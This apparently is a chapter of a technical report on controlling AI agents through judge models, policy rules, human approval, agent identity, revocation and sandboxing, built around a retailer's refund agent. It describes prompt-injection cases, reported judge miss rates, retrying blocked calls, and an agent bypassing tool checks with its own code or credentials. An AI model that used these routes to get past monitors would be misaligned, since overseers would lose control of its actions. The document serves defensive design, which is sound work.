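Google calls its rules for a judge model semantic governance policies. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, described them in November 2026, when they were in preview. An administrator writes the rules in plain English. AWS translates such text into Cedar, but Google's judge reads the rules as written every time the agent proposes a tool call. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the process, which for a refund would go like this:

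1. The model returns a response that contains a call to the refund tool.
2. Google's Agent Gateway intercepts the response on its way from the model to the agent, identifies the agent and fetches its rules.
3. The judge receives the rules, the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the proposed call.
4. The judge checks whether the call complies with the company's rules. It also checks whether the call matches what the user asked for.
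5. If the call passes both checks, the response continues unchanged. If it fails either one, a denial message replaces the call, and the agent has nothing to run.

Google's judge intercepts a call in step 2, earlier than AWS's gateway, which receives a call only when the agent sends it to a tool. The judge can therefore refuse a call to a function in the agent's own code, which a tool gateway would miss. But it checks only the proposed call, so if the agent runs a program, the judge doesn't check what the program does. It also doesn't check ordinary conversation, so the agent could still promise a credit that no tool can issue.

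Pogorelec retells Google's example of an agent that works for a finance department. It has tools for finding and opening documents on a shared drive, for emailing people and for deleting drafts. The company has written a single rule for it: until the earnings release, quarterly results may go only to company addresses, no matter how urgent the request is or how senior the person making it. An email to the company's controller passes, but one to an outside investor, copied to a private Gmail account, breaks the rule. The agent then reads a planning document in which someone has hidden an instruction to delete a folder of drafts. The intent check blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it, even though the rule doesn't cover deletion.

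The intent check is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules, so nobody has to foresee the attack. It is less useful against the retailer's own customers. If a customer asks for a 400-dollar refund, the refund matches what the user wants, and only a company rule can stop it.

By default, the denial includes the judge's reason so the agent can explain the refusal. The retailer can substitute a fixed message, which makes sense if a dishonest customer could learn the limit from the reason.

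#### What the judge takes on trust

The judge model has access only to the text it receives, so Google recommends putting facts that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, in the agent's system instructions.

In an example from Google Cloud's *Best practices*, a judge model enforces a rule against starting a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The judge refuses when the user simply tells the agent to start. When the user writes that a vice president has approved the 50,000-dollar budget, the judge accepts that statement as approval and allows the call, although nobody has checked with the vice president. That may be good enough when the user is an employee, who could lose their job for lying, but a customer could make the same claim in a complaint. For refunds, the approval should come from a record that the customer can't create or change.

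Google Cloud also advises administrators to state exact limits and use the names of the tool's arguments. A cap of 50 dollars on account credits follows this advice, but a rule against refunding "angry shoppers" outside business hours does not, because "angry" is subjective and the hours lack a time zone. The advice is sensible, but a policy language could often enforce such exact rules more reliably than a judge model. A judge is mainly useful for conditions that a policy language can't enforce reliably, such as whether a complaint describes a fault.

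#### When the judge gives no verdict

Google also offers a dry-run mode and recommends starting with it. In this mode, the judge evaluates every call and logs its verdict and reason but blocks nothing. Auditors have to check for this mode, as they do for AWS's LOG_ONLY mode.

According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the judge doesn't support streamed model responses, and a streamed call produces no verdict or an error. An agent that relies on the judge therefore has to wait for each complete response, which makes a chat feel slower. A developer who later turns streaming on to please customers may not realise that this affects the refund check.

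The judge also receives only requests whose address matches a list in the gateway's settings. If the retailer switches to another company's model and nobody adds that company's address, the judge doesn't receive the new model's calls, even though the rules still appear in Google's console. Comparing the number of refund calls with the number of logged verdicts can reveal the problem.

### A written threshold for a classifier's score

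AWS offers a hybrid. Its Guardrails service includes classifiers, which are models that sort text into fixed categories, such as hate speech, prompt injection or passwords, and return a score from 0 to 1. A Cedar rule can now call a classifier and compare the score with a threshold. A rule against hateful emails from the retailer's agent could look like this:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"send_email",
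  resource
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(["HATE"], [context.input.message])["HATE"]
    .confidenceScore
    .greaterThan(decimal("0.2"))
};
```

The model supplies the score, and the rule sets the action taken on it. This makes the policy easier to discuss than a judge's overall verdict, because anyone can read the threshold and argue for a different one, such as 0.3. The retailer can log scores on real traffic before choosing the threshold that best balances false alarms against misses. But AWS defines the categories, and none of them covers whether a customer has described a fault.

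In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) tested a similar rule against violent language. The gateway blocked an English threat every time. It blocked a Japanese threat to beat someone up in only three of four identical attempts, probably because the score varied around the threshold of 0.2. A fixed threshold can therefore still produce different verdicts on the same input.

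Jinno also tried a rule that withholds an agent's answer if it contains an email address. With a streaming agent, the gateway could not evaluate the output and returned an error for every response, which breaks the agent but in a way the developer notices.

### How often judge models are wrong

The most detailed measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, a judge model replaces most of the user permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter first answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the judge examines the same material again and reasons before deciding.

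| | Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real calls | Dangerous actions allowed, 52 real cases | Data leaks allowed, 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17 percent rate is based on about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. But the 52 cases were real mistakes by an agent that was trying to help, which makes them more informative than invented attacks.

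In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a code change, and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Google's marketing example carries a similar risk because its judge also checks the conversation for something that resembles approval.

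Anthropic gives the judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, to make it harder to mislead. It removes the agent's explanations, which might contain a convincing excuse, and the tool results, which might contain planted instructions. Adding this material made the judge perform worse in tests on the real cases. But without it, the judge can't determine where a detail came from. If the retailer's agent refunds order 12345 and the customer never mentioned that number, the judge has no way to check whether the agent found it in the database or made it up.

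Later versions did better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge blocked 89% of a set of clearly dangerous commands. The judge's miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context about the systems it protects.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of planted instructions, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the judge's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, since 19.0% of attacks succeeded without OpenAI's own automatic review and 5.8% succeeded with it.

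The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so a miss rate measured on one model may underestimate the miss rate on the next.

### Why varying verdicts matter for an audit

A judge model can't guarantee the repeatable results that Kaptein and colleagues require of a rule. Google itself warns that verdicts may vary.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how consistently a model labels tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The model labelled each of 20 tools ten times. The ten clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the ten difficult ones got different action labels on different runs. The model was therefore less consistent on borderline cases, which are also the ones people dispute.

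Suppose a customer complains that the agent refused a refund in March. If the auditor runs the judge model again in June and it allows the refund, that doesn't show that the March verdict was a mistake or that anyone altered the record. The auditor has to rely on the stored verdict and reason, but the reason is also text from a model and may not describe what produced the verdict. An audit of a judge model should therefore also measure its error rate on a large set of labelled cases, and repeat the measurement whenever the model or the wording of the rules changes.

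When a judge's verdicts vary, retrying a blocked call also makes it more likely to get through. If a judge blocks a certain call three times in four, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four attempts gets through is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Anthropic limits retries by stopping the model after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session and asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

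### Pausing a run for approval

A person can take much longer to answer than a judge model, so the software has to be able to stop in the middle of a task. Suppose the agent proposes a 400-dollar refund and the retailer requires a manager's approval:

1. A check returns "ask a person" instead of allowing or denying the call.
2. The software saves the conversation and the pending call with its exact arguments. The manager may not answer until tomorrow, and the server may restart before then.
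3. The manager receives a request that describes the refund.
4. When the answer arrives, the software loads the saved run and checks that the answer belongs to this call and comes from someone who may approve it.
5. If the manager approved, the software runs the saved call and gives the model the result. Otherwise the model gets a refusal and continues from there.

In step 5, the software should run the saved call because the model might return a different amount if asked to propose the refund again. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend tying each approval to the exact action and checking again if the arguments change. The manager's approval may also go out of date during the wait, for example if the customer phones and receives the money, so the software should repeat its other checks just before it pays.

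#### How MCP splits an approval into two requests

A tool can also request approval itself. Under older versions of MCP, a server that needed an answer in the middle of a call had to keep a connection open while it waited. The July 2026 revision replaced this with what Model Context Protocol (2026) calls multi-round-trip requests. When the agent's software calls the refund tool, the server returns "input_required" and a list of questions instead of issuing the refund. The software gets the answers and resends the original call with them attached.

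The connection can close between the two requests, and a different copy of the server can handle the second. The database company Supabase welcomed the change because its tools can now confirm the price of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before they act.

The retailer still has to decide who answers the question. MCP describes it as one for the user, but here the user is the customer who wants the money, so the retailer's software has to send it to a manager instead. The payment server can't check that a manager answered, because it receives only the software's reply, which would be the same if a bug filled in "yes" automatically. A server that requires proof would need an approval signed by the manager's own account.

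Rules that count requests also need care, because a 400-dollar refund now produces two calls for 400 dollars each. A cap on the requested total could count the refund as 800 dollars.

### How carefully people review

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests.

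Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. The judge in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

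Anthropic has an interest in this result, since auto mode lets customers run its agent for longer. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A developer who could lose a real database might be more careful, though in Anthropic's data on real use, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of harm to files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

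Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. They had no background in software and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the seven. They had far fewer prompts to read than Anthropic's testers, the prompts were in plain language, and suspicious actions were common. Yan's definition of overreach is broad and includes calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved, perhaps because they found it helpful.

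#### What the prompt shows

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better permission prompts help people judge an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both fine, so a prompt that shows only the last step looks harmless. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

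| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe. In real use, unsafe requests are rare, and people would probably look less closely.

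A prompt that shows the retailer's manager only "refund 400 dollars, order 12345" is therefore a weak control. The manager also needs to see the price of the order, the customer's complaint and any earlier refunds. That information should come from the retailer's own records, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction may describe its action misleadingly.

### Which actions a person should approve

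One response to approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. Approving a whole plan at once can also reduce the number of prompts.

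The case for selective approval is that people's attention is limited. A manager who has clicked through 50 harmless refunds is less likely to notice the fifty-first. Hossain and colleagues add that software should settle what it can and ask people only when it is uncertain. Their monitor, which tracks where data came from, reduced the number of unsafe actions one agent carried out in 120 runs from 52 to 6 without asking anyone. It also returns a third verdict, "unknown", when evidence is missing. Sending those cases to a person would avoid blocking legitimate work just because a record is incomplete.

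One argument for asking a person about every consequential action is that a judge model can make errors no person sees, such as wrongly clearing a refund. The 17% miss rate was for an agent's ordinary mistakes, without an attacker. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews each action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes infrastructure changes. A named approver can also be asked to explain the decision later, which matters where the law requires human oversight.

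Yan's experiment slightly weakens the argument that people are more alert when they receive fewer prompts. One group received prompts only for the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven overreaching ones. These participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18 actions. The sessions were short, so fatigue may not have had time to build up.

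Another group in the same study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This group blocked the least overreach, about 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Writing rules helped little because most people put off the decision.

The choice between a judge model and a person depends on how many actions count as consequential. At 33 seconds each, 20 large refunds a day would take a manager 11 minutes, so the retailer can have a person approve every refund above 100 dollars. Reviewing 2,000 refunds of all sizes would take more than 18 hours, and nobody would read them properly. A coding agent that asks for approval hundreds of times a day is closer to the second case, so a judge model is probably safer than a tired developer.

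Experienced users seem to develop a different arrangement on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. This can work for code, which a developer can usually restore, but it is too late to interrupt an agent once it has sent an email.

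Whatever the retailer chooses, it can measure how well its reviewers perform by occasionally inserting fake refund requests that managers should refuse, with payment disabled, and counting how many they approve. If managers approve most of them, requiring their signature delays refunds and provides little protection.

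## Agent identity, delegated authority and revocation

A rule such as "only the refund agent may issue refunds" works only if the software applying it can identify the calling agent. Suppose the refund tool had an argument called "agent", and the rule checked that it contained "refund-agent". The model writes the arguments, so any of the retailer's agents could issue a refund by filling in that name, either by mistake or because someone had planted an instruction in a complaint.

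The identity therefore has to come from software outside the model, usually as a credential that the framework or platform attaches to the call. The model also shouldn't be able to pass the credential on. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If one ends up in the model's context, a planted instruction could get the agent to email it to a stranger, who could then call the refund tool from another computer. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

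An identity shows which agent made a call but not why. A refund agent that follows a planted instruction still has the refund agent's identity, so the retailer still needs its 100-dollar limit.

### Borrowed, shared and own identities

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. An agent can also use a service account, which is an account for software, and several agents often share one. A third option is to give each agent its own identity, which takes more work to set up.

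| | Employee's login | Shared service account | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the payment log records | The employee | The shared account | The agent, and the user too if the platform passes that on |
| What a rule can tell apart | One employee from another, but not the employee from the agent | These agents from other software, but not from each other | Each agent |
| What the agent may do | Everything the employee may do | Everything any of the agents needs | What this agent needs |
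| Who loses access if the retailer revokes it | The employee as well | All the agents | This agent |

Suppose a retailer's log shows that an employee named Maria refunded $400. If her agent uses her login, nobody can tell from the log whether she or the agent issued the refund, and Maria can plausibly deny it. If five agents share an account and one misbehaves, the retailer has to stop all five. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* therefore requires that each agent's access can be revoked separately. DataRobot has a commercial interest because it sells agent software, but NIST also recommends separate identifiers and credentials for agents, tied to the user or system that operates them.

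Even then, some logs don't identify agents. Microsoft says the activity logs of Microsoft Graph, its interface to email, files and other company data, record agents as ordinary applications or users. An auditor has to match those entries with the sign-in logs to see which came from agents.

### How Google, Microsoft and AWS identify an agent

Google's Agent Identity uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes how it works:

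1. When the retailer deploys an agent, Google gives it a unique name, which includes the address of the cloud resource that hosts it, and a certificate. The certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically.
2. To use a Google service, the agent requests an access token. Google ties the token cryptographically to the certificate.
3. The agent presents the token over a connection on which it also has to prove that it holds the certificate's private key.

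A stranger who was emailed only the token couldn't use it, because the third step would fail. For outside services that need an ordinary key or password, Google stores the credential in a vault, and the agent uses its identity to get access. When the agent runs with Google's gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the gateway decrypts users' credentials, so the agent never has them in readable form.

This protects against theft more than against misuse by the agent itself. Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents* includes commands that read the certificate from a file in the agent's container and request a token. If the agent has a tool that runs code in that container, the model could probably run the same commands and call a service without going through the framework's hooks. The protection can also be switched off. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent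 Gateway* includes a setting that appears to do this, with a link to the opt-out instructions, so a retailer that copies the code should check whether it wants that setting.

In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a developer first creates a blueprint, a template from which the company can create many agent identities. According to Microsoft, an agent identity has no credentials of its own, and the blueprint uses its credentials to get tokens for its agents. This makes it easy to manage a hundred similar agents, but anyone who obtains the blueprint's credential may be able to act as any of them. The retailer would be wise to give the refund agent a separate blueprint from agents that only answer questions.

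Blueprints also make permissions harder to audit. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found that permissions an agent inherits from its blueprint don't appear when an administrator looks up the agent itself. Microsoft blocks some powerful permissions for all agents but allows others. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agents, Microsoft blocked 97. One of the blocked permissions would have let an agent create and change every application in the company's directory, but Microsoft allowed a similar permission to update those applications, which includes adding new credentials.

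AWS's equivalent is AgentCore Identity, which *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) lists alongside the platform's gateway and other services. In AWS's refund example, the gateway took the name "refund-agent" from a signed token and compared it with the Cedar rule. That check is reliable as long as no other agent can get a token with that name. If the retailer's developers give all their agents the same login, the rule can't tell them apart.

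### When the customer may see one account and the agent all of them

The refund agent serves every customer, so its permissions have to cover every customer's record. If a customer asks for her neighbour's address, a database that checks only the agent's permissions will return it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority uses that authority for someone who doesn't have it.

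For look-ups, the agent should get a record only if both it and Anna are allowed to see it. The usual way to arrange this is OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. In the version that Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes, Anna's look-up would go like this:

1. Anna logs in to the retailer's chat application, which receives a token that names her.
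2. The application sends this token to the agent's blueprint.
3. The blueprint uses its own credential to get a second token, which identifies the refund agent.
4. The agent sends both tokens to Entra and asks for access to the customer database.
5. Entra checks that Anna's token was meant for this blueprint and that the second token belongs to one of the blueprint's agents. It then issues a token for the database that lets the agent act for Anna.

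The model can't switch to the neighbour's identity, because it would need a token from the neighbour's login. But the database still has to use the name in the token to decide which records it can return. If it accepts any valid token and returns the record for whichever account number the model put in the tool call, Anna gets her neighbour's address anyway.

Paying the refund needs a different rule because Anna isn't allowed to move the retailer's money, so requiring both her and the agent to have permission would block every refund. The agent has to pay on its own authority, while Anna's identity limits which orders it may refund. The refund tool therefore has to check that the caller is the refund agent, which may pay up to 100 dollars, and that order 12345 belongs to Anna.

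When an employee uses the agent, the lower of the employee's and the agent's refund limits should apply. Otherwise an employee who may refund only 50 dollars could ask the agent to refund 100.

Sometimes no single user's permissions fit an agent's task. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several parties within one task. If the retailer's agent works through 200 complaints overnight, it may find no customers logged in and have to use its own authority for all of them. The retailer could then use ordinary code to give the agent access to one complaint and its order at a time.

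### Passing work to another agent

Suppose one agent sorts complaints and passes Anna's to the refund agent. The simplest method is for the sorting agent to pass on its own token as well. The refund agent can then do everything the sorting agent can, and the log names the wrong agent. It is better for the sorting agent to exchange its token for a narrower one at each step:

| Step | Who receives authority | What it allows |
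|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting agent | Read Anna's orders and request refunds up to 100 dollars each |
| 2 | Refund agent | Refund up to 60 dollars on order 12345 in the next ten minutes |
| 3 | Payment tool | Pay 60 dollars once for order 12345 |

The service that issues the tokens has to enforce the narrowing by refusing any request for more authority than the old token carries, because a planted instruction could get the sorting agent to ask for more. Each token should also name its intended recipient, so that other services can reject it if someone passes it on. On Google Cloud, the calling agent requests a token for the exact address of the agent it wants to reach.

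The standards for this are still developing. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, which allow permissions as detailed as those in the table. It also points to Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry the original authority along a chain of people and agents, narrowing it at each handover.

Narrow tokens don't prevent every violation. In the example from Kaptein and colleagues, the bank's advisory and trading agents could each stay within their permissions and still break the rule that separates the two departments.

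#### When the second agent belongs to another company

Suppose the refund agent asks a courier company's agent to collect the broken kettle. The retailer can check that the request goes to the courier, but the courier decides which model its agent uses, what instructions it gets and whether it passes the job to a subcontractor. The courier also keeps the logs. If something goes wrong, the retailer can stop sending requests and revoke any tokens it has issued, but it can't disable the courier's agent or get Anna's address back. The retailer's contract with the courier therefore has to cover the matters its software can't control, such as subcontracting, logs and the handling of customer data.

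The problem also arises when a retailer installs a vendor's agent in its own Entra directory. Compass Security found that the vendor keeps the blueprint's credential. Anyone with that credential can sign in to the retailer's directory and create more agents from the same blueprint. These can inherit the permissions that the retailer approved for the first agent, so an administrator who approves one agent may unknowingly be approving any number of them.

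### Registries and changed agents

A registry is an organisation's list of its agents. Each entry should name at least the agent's owner, purpose and current version, so that someone who finds an unusual refund issued by an agent knows whom to contact.

Microsoft distinguishes between an owner, who manages the agent technically, and a sponsor, who answers for why the company has it. In Compass Security's tests, blueprint owners could make every change the testers tried, including adding credentials, while sponsors could only add more sponsors. This division lets a department head be responsible for an agent without being able to impersonate it. Microsoft also offers workflows that reassign agents to new sponsors when people change jobs.

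A registry may not include every agent. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, older versions of its agent-building products may have created agents as ordinary applications, without agent identities. A rule for "all agent identities" would not apply to those agents.

Google's platform has a similar problem. If a developer deploys an agent without choosing the agent identity option, the agent gets a default service account and doesn't appear in the list from which administrators choose agents for Google's plain-language rules. Google Cloud notes that this happens silently. An administrator could write rules for every agent in the list and not know that the refund agent was missing.

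An entry can also go out of date when someone changes the agent. To detect this, the retailer could store a hash of the agent's instructions, tool list, model name and framework version. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact contents of a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different one. If a developer later changes "100 dollars" to "1,000 dollars" in the instructions, the new hash won't match the stored one, and the platform can refuse to start the agent until someone approves the new version. Software outside the agent has to calculate the new hash, because a tampered agent could report the old one.

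Hashes produce false alarms because even correcting a typo changes the hash. They also miss changes outside the files, such as when a provider updates a model without changing its name or a tool on someone else's server starts to behave differently.

A new version of an agent doesn't necessarily get new permissions. Google bases an agent's identity on where it runs, so if the retailer replaces the agent's instructions but keeps the same cloud resource, the new version presumably keeps the same name and permissions. If the retailer wants a new review for each version, it has to build that into its release process.

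### Stopping an agent

If the retailer notices that its agent is paying refunds to people who never ordered anything, it can stop the agent in several ways, but most of them leave something running.

| Measure | When it takes effect | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | Before the agent's next step, if the software running the loop responds | The tool call already under way; the agent's other sessions |
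| Cut off model access | At the next request to the model | The current tool call; programs the agent has scheduled |
| Disable the agent's identity | At the next request for a token | Calls with tokens the agent already has |
| Revoke existing tokens | At the next call, if the tool checks with the issuer; otherwise when the token expires | Calls the tool has already accepted |
| Block refunds at the payment system | At the next refund request | Everything else the agent does |

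The delay in the third row occurs because many tools check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* confirms that an ordinary application's existing tokens remain valid after deactivation until they expire. Agent identities use the same underlying kind of account, so they probably behave the same way.

In one of Compass Security's tests, an agent's token lasted about ten minutes. At twelve refunds a minute, roughly the rate Anthropic's lowest usage tier allowed, the retailer's agent could issue another 120 refunds in that time. With the 100-dollar limit per refund, those could still cost 12,000 dollars.

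Microsoft has a faster way to revoke access for some applications. According to Collab365, a community site for users of Microsoft's software, it works only for supported applications in a single company's directory that call Microsoft Graph. The application also has to request the right kind of token. This method would not help with a payment system outside Microsoft.

The retailer should therefore first block refunds at the payment system, then disable the agent's identity and end its sessions, in that order. Cutting off model access is usually a poor first choice because it may also stop the retailer's other agents.

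#### Stopping all agents at once

Microsoft also gives administrators three policies for blocking all agents in a company. The first blocks agents that use their own identities, the second blocks agents with user accounts, and the third stops people from signing in to agents. A retailer that turned on only the third would end its customer chats, but an agent that works unattended at night would keep running.

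Microsoft recommends starting all three in report-only mode, which, like AWS's LOG_ONLY mode, blocks nothing. This is good advice in normal conditions, but in an emergency someone has to remember to switch the mode, so the retailer should practise this beforehand.

A general block also has drawbacks. Microsoft warns that other products may fail without explanation, and that teams may respond by running their agents under ordinary application accounts, where they are harder to spot. The block may therefore make the next incident harder to investigate.

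Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. Microsoft's rules partly reflect this, since sponsors cannot re-enable a disabled agent and have to ask an owner or administrator (*Manage Agent Identities End User*, 2026).

#### Half-finished work and sub-agents

None of these measures undoes what the agent has already done. If the retailer stops the agent between the refund and the email, Anna has her money but no confirmation. She may complain again, and a new session might refund her a second time. Before restarting the agent, the retailer needs a list of completed refunds from the payment system so it can finish or reverse each case.

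The retailer's software should also recheck the agent's status just before it pays a refund that was waiting for approval. Suppose the agent proposes a 400-dollar refund at noon, the retailer disables the agent at two, and a manager approves the saved call at four. Without this check, if the software pays with its own credentials, the refund goes through even though the agent no longer has access.

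Sub-agents may also keep working, because disabling one agent identity in Entra doesn't affect others. A refund agent with its own identity can continue after the retailer disables the sorting agent that gave it the job. Disabling the blueprint stops all agents created from it from getting new tokens, which is another reason not to put unrelated agents under one blueprint. If the company deletes the blueprint, Microsoft also removes all its agent identities, and the company has 30 days to restore them. Disabling is safer during an investigation because it leaves everything in place.

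Some agents can also renew their access while nobody is using them. Microsoft's flow for acting on a user's behalf allows refresh tokens, which let an agent get new access tokens for background work. If the retailer revokes only the current access token, the agent can request another. Disabling the agent's identity should prevent that, because the agent also needs a fresh token from its blueprint each time it renews its access.

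### Standards work in 2026

No finished standard covers agent identity as a whole. Companies mostly adapt older ones, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, and NIST is trying to show them how.

NIST began its project in February by releasing a draft concept paper for comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In an August post, NIST drew on those comments and argued that most of the problems are old ones, such as shared passwords, keys that never expire and overly broad permissions. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. NIST also plans an online resource hub and further publications.

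The most concrete result so far is a set of final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, which NIST (2026) wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and published on 15 September. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. They apply to agents only indirectly. An agent's tokens need the same protection, but the guidelines don't settle how much authority one agent may pass to another.

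In August, Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Consumers' own agents are probably the hardest case. If Anna gives her AI assistant her password and has it request a refund on the retailer's website, the retailer sees an ordinary login and may not be able to tell that an agent is using it. The retailer can't register the agent or narrow its permissions, and can stop it only by locking Anna out as well. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is still in its early phases. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords until the secure method is also easy.

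## Isolating the agent and limiting its network access

Checks on named tools work best when each tool does one thing. The refund tool only moves money, so a policy engine can decide by comparing the amount with a 100-dollar threshold. A tool that runs code is harder to check because a single call can contain any number of actions.

Suppose the retailer wants a monthly report on refunds and gives its agent a tool called "run_code". The model writes a 60-line program and proposes one call with the program as the argument. If the policy engine permits the call, the program might read 2,000 orders, save a chart and start two other programs. The engine makes a single decision covering all these actions, mostly about whether the agent may run code at all.

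Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email. The company's rules cover the agent's email tool, but the new function bypasses it. For the same reason, they regard checks inside the agent's process as only self-regulation.

The engine could try to analyse the program before running it, but what a program does often depends on data it receives only while running. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will take a certain action. An engine that refused every program it couldn't fully analyse would refuse many useful programs. A judge model can often spot problems in the code, but it misses some.

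The simplest solution is to give the agent no code tool. The refund agent doesn't need one, and a separate agent with no access to payments can write the report. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues thought that most agents in companies still lacked unrestricted code execution.

If an agent does need to run code, the retailer can control what that code can reach. Any program has to go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, however the model wrote it. A check at that level can therefore cover every action, which restores complete mediation. The check can block a connection to the payment system, but it is cruder because it can't distinguish one refund from another.

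### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox can separate the agent's programs from the rest of the computer in several ways:

- **Process sandbox.** The operating system denies a program, and everything that program starts, access to certain files and connections. It starts almost immediately.
- **Container.** The program gets its own files and its own list of running programs, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers. A flaw in the kernel could therefore let code out.
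- **Virtual machine.** The program gets its own kernel, and a separate layer called a hypervisor keeps the machine apart from the host. This is usually the strongest separation but also the slowest to start. A micro virtual machine leaves out most of the usual parts so that it starts faster.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes all three approaches. Anthropic runs code from its chat product in containers on its own servers, with a layer called gVisor between the code and the host's kernel. The coding agent Claude Code uses a process sandbox on the developer's computer. Claude Cowork, meant for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop because Anthropic doesn't expect those users to judge whether a command is safe.

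As long as the isolation software has no exploitable flaw, code in the sandbox can't read or change anything on the host or in another customer's session, except what someone has deliberately shared with it. The code can still damage or misuse anything inside the sandbox. The provider sets up the isolation on a hosted service, while a company's developers or IT department set it up on the company's own machines.

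The main drawback of isolating an agent in a container is the wait for the container to start. Anthropic's managed service originally ran the agent's loop and its code in one container, so every session had to wait, even if the agent never ran any code. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company moved the loop out of the container and now starts one only when the model asks for it. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile, which reflects the slowest sessions, fell by more than 90%. With this design, an agent that only looks up orders and issues refunds would avoid the delay.

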